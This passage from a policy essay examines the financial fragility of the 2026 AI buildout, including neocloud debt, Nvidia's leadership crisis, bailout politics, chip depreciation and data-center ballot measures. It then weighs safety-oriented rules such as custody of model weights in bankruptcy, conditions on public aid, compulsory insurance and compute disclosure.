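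CoreWeave could not easily have paid, because its operating profit covered only about a quarter of its interest. Jacobides reports that in the three months to September it made $207 million in operating profit and incurred $846 million in interest. Huang nevertheless said on October 15 that CoreWeave needed no backstop. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Nvidia's Huang says CoreWeave needs no backstop* that the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt that day implied a 60% chance of default.

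Then Huang admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Nvidia lost about $450 billion of market value in the days that followed. He resigned on November 12, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily. Shares in CoreWeave fell about 9% that day and shares in another neocloud, Nebius, fell 16%, although Nebius had also published a weak forecast.

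Nvidia's signed guarantees didn't depend on who ran the company, but investors were more worried about the ones it had not yet signed. Some told Nolan that Kress already seemed more hesitant about new deals, and Elon Musk claimed that many of Nvidia's important agreements were only handshakes with Huang. A neocloud that has to keep borrowing can fail if Nvidia doesn't give it another guarantee, even if Nvidia honors every existing one.

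### How the government helped end it

On November 17 Nvidia's chairman told investors that the company didn't intend to bring Huang back. Trump spent the week arguing that it should. According to Mollman (2026), in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, he phoned a board meeting on November 23 to make the case, and hours later Nvidia announced that its directors had voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. Nvidia's shares rose more than 30% that day.

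Vice President JD Vance also worked over the weekend to get the board two assurances it needed, that the administration didn't consider Huang a threat to national security and that he wasn't facing criminal charges. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026) attributes this account to the New York Times. Nvidia said in a statement that its board had relied on input from senior officials. CBS News' *Trump and tech leaders cheer Jensen Huang's Nvidia return* (2026) reports that a committee of directors was still investigating whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang, and that some members of Congress called the decision to reinstate him "reckless".

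Trump had several motives for wanting Jensen Huang back. In *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back*, Madhani and Rugaber (2026) report that Trump had staked the country's growth on AI, feared that Huang's departure was dragging down the stock market, and worried that a Chinese company might hire him. Huang was also a trusted adviser and had given money for the president's new ballroom. Trump held Nvidia investments worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025, so a 30% rise in their value would be worth between $3.75 million and $17.4 million.

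Trump said on December 1 that he had prevented a "market collapse" by pressing Nvidia to reinstate Huang, according to *Trump says he averted 'market collapse' by pressing Nvidia to reinstate Huang* (Casiano and Sorace, 2026).

The government gave a company security assurances during an unfinished investigation, partly because investors were losing money. It spent no public money, so this wasn't a bailout, and the decision wasn't about AI safety. Trump also told Nvidia to continue its internal investigation into whether it had obeyed export controls. But a president who gave such assurances to a chip supplier might also hesitate to let a regulator delay a model if the delay threatened to cause a crash.

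Huang's return did much less for the neoclouds' lenders than for shareholders.

| 2026 | Event | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|
| June | Sells bonds | Yield of 9.675% |
| Mid-October | Investors worry about AI debt | Yield of about 15% |
| November 12 | Huang resigns | Shares fall about 9% |
| November 23 | Huang returns | Shares rise more than 20% |
| November 25 | Worries about AI debt return | Cost of insuring its debt hits a record |

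The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt reached a record 15.34% of the insured amount per year on November 25, the Chinese financial site East Money reported, or about $1.5 million a year to insure $10 million. By a common rule of thumb, which assumes that lenders recover 40% of their money after a default, that implies a chance of default within five years of a little over 70%, up from 60% in mid-October. The true chance was probably lower, because sellers of such insurance also charge for taking the risk. CoreWeave's profits didn't cover its interest, and the president couldn't change that, though he could restore confidence in Nvidia.

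### "No AI company is too big to fail"

On November 19, while Huang was still out of office, Schiff published an article in the Wall Street Journal arguing against any rescue. In announcing the article, Schiff (2026) wrote that "No AI company is too big to fail" and that taxpayers should not fund a bailout. He then planned a Senate resolution against bailouts, the first such resolution by any senator. Semafor interpreted the plan as a sign that Democrats expected attacks on the companies' finances to appeal to voters, as quoted in Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026). Democrats had just won sweeping victories in the midterm elections, but many ambitious members of the party were still looking for the right message on AI, according to PBS News' *Trump's intervention on behalf of Jensen Huang* (2026).

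People on the left had been making the argument for months. In *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment*, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) blame the Obama administration for appearing to rescue bankers in 2009 while leaving ordinary people to cope alone. They think Democrats could win a lasting majority by refusing to rescue AI executives. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer's report for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, urges policymakers to prepare now for the companies' bailout demands.

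A government promise not to rescue anyone can change lending and borrowing before a bust. Suppose lenders think a neocloud has a 20% chance of failing in the next year, and that they would lose half their money if it did. They need about 10 percentage points of extra interest to cover the expected loss. If they believe the government would rescue them half the time, they need only 5 points. On $35.6 billion of debt, that expectation would save the neocloud about $1.8 billion a year in interest and encourage it to borrow more.

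Lenders may not believe the promise, though. A resolution that only states an opinion can't bind a later Congress, and a government facing a recession would have strong reasons to break the promise. The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt reached a record high two days after the government intervened for Nvidia, which is some evidence that investors weren't counting on help for neoclouds. Investors might have expected more generous treatment for OpenAI or a hyperscaler.

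Other politicians wanted to give the public a share of the industry or to tax it. Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a public investment fund that would receive half the shares of the big AI companies, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a tax on data centers. Trump was also considering government stakes. In *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026), the conservative magazine The New American objected that government stakes would concentrate power in Washington.

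Public ownership could make safety rules easier or harder to pass. If a government fund owned half of a lab, a rule that cut the lab's value by $10 billion would cost the fund $5 billion, so officials would have a new reason to oppose it. But they could use their votes as shareholders to demand tests without waiting for Congress to pass a law. Which effect mattered more would depend on whether the fund's managers had orders to make money.

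Most of this debate was about who should bear the losses, as the laws that followed earlier financial crashes would suggest. Senator Schiff is a partial exception, since he campaigned for independent safety monitors and against bailouts in the same autumn. Leicht had feared that anger about money would push catastrophic risk off the agenda, but Schiff, at least, addressed both during the boom.

### Data centers on the ballot

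Voters could restrain the industry more directly. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centers in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

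The industry lost to local opponents despite having far more money. A national election group can help a friendly candidate in a distant district, but persuading people to accept a building they don't want nearby is much harder. The industry's loss resembles the obsolescing bargain, in which a company loses bargaining power once it can't move its investment, except that most of these voters acted before the company had built anything.

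Opponents complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution. A town that limits construction for those reasons treats a data center that trains a frontier model the same as one that stores photographs. Its voters can't require a safety test, and a lab can train the same model in another state. Local opposition could slow AI development only if so many places refused data centers that the whole industry ran short of capacity.

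Restrictions on building may even help companies that already have data centers, because scarce capacity is worth more. A lab with long-term contracts would find it easier to resell capacity it didn't need, which would reduce its suppliers' losses if the lab failed. Companies that still have to build are worse off. Three days after the vote, the yield on one of CoreWeave's bonds passed 16%. *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026) notes that CNBC linked the rising cost of AI borrowing to new political hurdles for data centers.

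## What an AI bust would leave behind, and rules that could be ready for it

When earlier infrastructure booms ended, investors lost money but the public kept the railway track, power plants and cables. An AI bust would leave buildings, power connections, chips and trained models. Who ends up with them would matter for safety, and governments could decide some of that in advance.

### How long AI chips last

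Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, argues that this boom may leave the public with less than earlier booms did, partly because AI chips become obsolete or wear out in one to three years. Equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data center, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, so the parts that last for decades account for less of the cost.

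*How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) traces the claim that a GPU lasts one to three years to a single 2024 post quoting an unnamed Alphabet architect. Google and Microsoft kept several older chip models in their clouds until seven to nine years after launch, and retired them while they still worked. Those figures slightly overstate a typical chip's time in service, because the companies must have installed many of the chips after launch. Failure records also support Zeoli's argument. One research center ran 448 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 895 days and 608 of its newer H100s for 146 days, and replaced six in total.

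| Asset | Useful life | Who took over |
|---|---|---|
| American railroad track | About 40 years | A few large financial groups |
| Power plants of the 1920s and 1930s | 40 to 50 years | Regional monopolies |
| Nuclear reactors | At least 40 years | Independent power companies bought many |
| Fiber-optic cable of the 1990s | Much of it still in use | Large telecom carriers |
| AI chips | One to three years (Kshirsagar) or seven to nine (Zeoli) | Probably hyperscalers |

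A chip's rental price falls long before the chip fails. An H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. One-year contracts had fallen to $1.70 an hour by October 2025, then recovered to $2.35 by March 2026 as capacity ran short. Kshirsagar had predicted that two-year-old H100s would be comparatively worthless in a 2027 bust. H100s older than that still rented for good prices in 2026, though during a shortage.

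Zeoli estimates that an H100 costs about $0.40 an hour to run, and assumes it runs 6,132 hours a year. At a rent of $2.35 an hour, the owner earns about $12,000 a year above that cost. If a glut cut the rent to $1, the owner would earn about $3,700. Ignoring interest, a buyer who expected three more years of use could pay at most $36,000 for the chip at the higher rent and $11,000 at the lower one. The rent would have fallen by 57% and the resale value by 69%, but the owner would still make money by keeping the chip running.

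Actual sale prices could be even lower. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that few people trade used AI chips and that specialized equipment can sell for far less than it is worth to its current owner. A bust would therefore probably leave plenty of chips that still work but are worth much less as collateral.

### The dispute over depreciation

Companies record the cost of a chip as depreciation, spread over its expected life, so assuming a longer life raises reported profit. The investor Michael Burry claims that large technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some equipment from six years to five in early 2025, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years.

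Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, replies that both companies could be right, because they may plan to use their equipment differently. Suppose a chip costs $40,000. A company that keeps it for six years, until it is worthless, should record $6,667 a year in depreciation. A company that expects to sell it for $20,000 after three years should record the same amount.

Zeoli sees a different problem. A chip earns most of its money early, but companies charge the same depreciation every year, so their profits look unusually good while they are buying many new chips. In his model, depreciation equals 29% of the cash a fleet generates if the fleet grows by 75% a year, and 40% if it stops growing. A company that merely stopped expanding would therefore report lower profit margins, which could frighten lenders even if every chip still worked and had a customer.

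### Who would keep the benefits

Kshirsagar's other reason is that AI's customers may keep less of the gains from using it than railroad customers did. American railroads charged by weight and distance, so a farmer who switched to a more valuable crop kept the extra income. The railroads couldn't easily see which farms were most profitable, and they lacked the skills to run farms themselves. Hyperscalers that sell access to AI models can see how customers use the models. They already make software that competes with some of those customers, and no regulator limits what hyperscalers charge.

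The point about prices seems weaker than the others. Electricity companies also charged by use, and Kshirsagar accepts that AI companies charge uniform published rates. A law firm and a student pay the same for the same query, so if the answer is worth more to the firm, the firm keeps the extra value. Sellers could take much more of that value if a bust left only two or three of them, which is what Kshirsagar fears.

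His main counterexample is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They don't wear out, and copying one costs almost nothing, so they could spread the benefits of AI after a crash, much as old fiber-optic cable helped internet companies. But if an open model turns out to be dangerous, nobody can take back the copies people have already downloaded.

### Which companies would fail first

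In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) found signs of a bubble in parts of the industry in May 2026. They were most worried about private AI labs, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data centers. The largest listed suppliers had high margins and substantial revenue.

Neoclouds would probably fail first, because they have to keep borrowing. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* is about how many of them the market and Nvidia can support. In October 2026, shares in Elice, a South Korean neocloud, fell more than 32% on their first day of trading, according to Burns (2026), in *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks*. Before AI shares fell worldwide, investors had applied for almost 400 times as many shares as Elice offered.

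The prices of CoreWeave's debt give some idea of who would lose money in a bust. In the same month, one of its unsecured bonds traded at about 79 cents on the dollar, while an $8.5 billion secured loan traded at about 99 cents. Investors apparently thought the assets behind the loan would keep most of their value even if CoreWeave defaulted.

A neocloud could go bankrupt with every chip in use. *CoreWeave's Demand is There, $41.6B of Corporate Debt Remains* (Sirois, 2026) reports that CoreWeave and Nebius both had more demand than they could meet in November. If such a company failed only because it couldn't refinance its debt, new owners could take over its data centers and serve the same customers. Compute wouldn't become much cheaper, and the bankruptcy might barely affect the labs.

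A fall in demand would do more damage. CoreWeave's chief executive argues that its signed contracts, worth $104 billion in June, more than cover its debts. But much of that sum depends on Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI (Deutscher, 2026, *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns*). If OpenAI couldn't raise money and stopped paying, CoreWeave and Oracle would lose revenue together, and companies that had guaranteed their debts would have to pay. Investors already expect trouble to spread this way. On October 14, when a chart of CoreWeave's bond yields alarmed them, Oracle's shares fell 8.8% and the server maker Dell's fell about 11.3%.

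Leicht expects the leading labs to survive with lower valuations, less compute and slightly less access to talent. That seems reasonable for a bust in 2027, but less certain for one later in the decade, when the labs' bills will be larger.

### What happened when Chinese AI shares fell

The fall in Chinese AI stocks is an early, limited test of what a bust would leave behind. The STAR50, an index of Chinese AI and chip companies, fell 40% in less than four months and lost about $480 billion in market value, according to The Straits Times' *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026). Traders blamed high prices, tax bills and the threat that the United States and other countries would ban Chinese equipment from their data centers.

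The effect on investment was still unclear. Fund managers expected fewer technology companies to list or sell new shares, which would leave less money for building. But companies plan data centers years ahead, so a few months of falling stock prices would not yet have changed much construction. Baker (2026), in *After the AI Bubble Crashes*, notes that Chinese AI companies' share of the world market was growing even as their stock prices collapsed.

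The Chinese government immediately responded by supporting the market. Beijing promised help and again sent in its "national team" of state investors, and technology shares then rose sharply, according to *Börsen*, a report by the German news agency dpa. When AI shares fell worldwide on November 6, Beijing's support limited the losses in mainland China, according to International Business Times' *Shanghai Composite Falls 1.1% as Global AI Rout Hits China Tech* (2026).

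This fits the prediction that governments will help an industry they consider strategically important. But Beijing had promoted AI shares to small investors, and it can direct state funds to buy them. An American government would find such purchases harder, and might face more pressure to punish the companies.

### Cheap compute and smaller safety teams

If demand fell, compute could become cheap enough for people who can't afford much of it now. Renting 1,000 H100s for 30 days costs about $1.7 million at $2.35 per GPU-hour, but would cost $360,000 at $0.50. That many GPUs for a month is far too little to train a frontier model, but enough to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model or run many copies of it.

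Kshirsagar thinks old chips would not let newcomers compete with companies that have the latest hardware. That would be bad for competition but somewhat reassuring for safety, since the most capable models would stay with a few large companies. The danger would come more from careless or criminal use of existing models. Most of California's frontier AI law would also not apply to small companies.

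Leicht says many AI researchers are "missionaries not mercenaries" and would stay through a bust. Safety researchers may be especially committed, but a lab short of money can still lay them off. Nonprofits might be unable to hire them, since the nonprofits' donors could have lost money too. The people who left would also take knowledge of a model's particular weaknesses, which a new owner of the model would need.

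### Custody of models in bankruptcy

Baker, an economist who opposes bailouts, would leave failed AI companies to the bankruptcy courts. Shareholders would lose everything, but the useful parts of each business would keep operating.

This works well for a data center. It is riskier for a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone with a copy has the model and can train away its safeguards. An American bankruptcy court generally tries to get the most money for creditors. Suppose a careful lab offers $8 billion for a failed competitor's models, and a company with no safety team offers $9 billion. The creditors would want the second offer. The government might be able to block a foreign buyer on national security grounds, but a careless American one would be harder to block.

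A custody rule could put an approved custodian in charge of a lab's model weights from the day the lab filed for bankruptcy. The custodian would pay security staff before other creditors, sell the weights only to a buyer that met the failed lab's security standards, and delete any dangerous model that no qualified buyer wanted. People who prefer bankruptcy to bailouts, as Baker does, would have good reason to support such a rule.

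Congress has already made a smaller exception for sensitive assets. Since 2005, courts have appointed ombudsmen to advise them when a bankrupt company wants to sell personal data in breach of its privacy policy. A court appointed one in the 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe. A custodian of AI models would need much stronger powers than an adviser has.

The main objection is that creditors would recover less, $1 billion less in the example, and would therefore charge labs more interest. A struggling lab could also sell its models just before filing for bankruptcy. To prevent that, the rule would have to cover every sale of sufficiently dangerous weights, whether or not the seller was bankrupt.

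### Safety conditions on public aid

Congress could decide now that any frontier lab rescued with a loan, guarantee or share purchase must accept outside testing and inspections. Ramzanali has proposed that the public receive ownership stakes in return for aid, and safety conditions could be added to those terms. There is a precedent in the nuclear insurance law of 1957, when Congress attached new safety reviews to help that the industry badly wanted.

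Baker and the House Progressive Caucus want no bailouts for AI companies. Setting bailout terms in advance might encourage lenders and labs to take more risks in the hope of a rescue, a problem Trout calls "charity hazard".

Conditions on aid might also fail to reach the labs. Baker would still have the government protect bank depositors and a failed insurer's annuity holders. If the insurer had lent money to data centers, aid for its customers would give the government no influence over the lab that used the data centers.

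Enforcement would also be difficult because withdrawing the money after a failed test could bankrupt the lab. A smaller, automatic penalty would be a more believable threat. For example, if the interest rate on a $20 billion government loan rose from 5% to 8% until the lab fixed the problem, the lab would pay an extra $600 million a year but could stay in business.

### Compulsory insurance and posted bonds

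Trout proposes requiring the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He prefers a specialized insurer, ideally a mutual that the labs own together. He would ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they cover, because they leave the risk with that company.

In the earlier release example, owners who owed 50 preferred to release early, despite a 10% chance of an accident that would do 100 of harm to outsiders. An insurer that knew the risk would charge at least 10 to cover the expected harm. The owners would then have 5 left after a successful release, or 4.5 on average, which is less than the 10 they would keep by waiting.

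The result depends on the insurer estimating the risk correctly. If it thought the chance of an accident was only 1%, it might charge 1. Releasing would then be worth 12.6 to the owners, so they would go ahead. Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes set prices too low to win customers, or encouraged companies to tick boxes and hide information. Insurance could also weaken the case for direct regulation if politicians thought it had solved the problem.

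A bust could also reduce the insurance available for AI accidents. Trout and colleagues warn that insurers can withdraw suddenly, as they did from terrorism cover after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They estimate that an AI catastrophe causing about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it led to a slowdown and insurers pulled out. A mutual that relied on members to pay after an accident would have a similar weakness. If five labs each promised $10 billion and two went bankrupt, the mutual would lose $20 billion of its $50 billion in cover.

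Money paid in advance would be safer. Trout and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds, whose buyers receive interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. A government could also require each lab to post its own bond, a deposit the lab would forfeit after a serious accident. In the release example, a deposit of 35 would make waiting and releasing equally attractive to the owners, and a larger one would make them wait. The deposit of 35 would have the same effect as 35 of future profits, but it wouldn't shrink if investors' expectations fell.

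The drawback of requiring a bond is that a lab in trouble can't spare the money for it. American coal companies must guarantee the cost of restoring the land they mine, but some states let large companies simply promise to pay. Several of the largest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion of such promises outstanding. AI labs would have to set aside cash for a bond while they could still raise it, and the cash would have to be protected from their other creditors.

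### Disclosure of compute obligations

Rajgopal tried to reconstruct Meta's fleet from public data to see how much an outsider could learn about a company's chips. He argues that investors need enough information to judge separately whether depreciation is too slow, how much a company must spend to keep up, and whether its investment pays.

Regulators could extend the idea to compute contracts. Each lab would report how much it owes and when, what it can cancel, whether it can resell unused capacity, and who has guaranteed its payments. These reports would provide much information that is now missing, especially about OpenAI. They would also help safety inspectors. If a lab with $10 billion in cash owed $12 billion in March and planned a major release in February, inspectors would know to look closely at the February tests.

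Labs could object that disclosure would reveal their plans to competitors and that suppliers would use the information in negotiations. Publishing a weak lab's payment dates might also scare off the lenders it needed. Confidential reports to a regulator, like those banks make to their supervisors, would reduce these problems but leave investors less informed. Disclosure alone also wouldn't make labs run more tests.

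### Why the best time to act is rarely the most popular

Trout calls AI a classic case of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in a 1980 book. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, changing it is expensive.

A law that required compute contracts to let labs stop paying during a safety pause would cost much less if it applied to contracts that labs had not yet signed. Suppose a lab wants this right for $2 billion a month of capacity during a three-month pause, and both the lab and its supplier think there is a 10% chance that it will need one. Before signing, the supplier might grant the right for about $600 million, its expected loss if the capacity would sit idle. Once a pause has begun, the supplier could demand up to $6 billion, the full price of the three months.

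About half of Anthropic's obligations were for leases that had not begun by September 30, 2026, and some of those leases still depended on permits. At the end of the year, officials who grant these permits could still ask for safety conditions before construction, much as British railway regulators did.

Public support may come only after a crash or an accident. Romano observed that legislators in a hurry tend to use whatever proposals are ready, so careful ones are worth drafting even if they can't pass yet. Custody rules and aid conditions might pass sooner, because they put little burden on a successful lab and executives who expect to succeed have less reason to fight them. These rules would work just as well if Congress passed them shortly before a bust.

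Congress can't wait as long to require insurance and bonds. Labs have to pay for them while business is good, which is when they have the most money to lobby against the requirement. After a bust, Congress might have the votes to require a large deposit when labs can no longer pay it.
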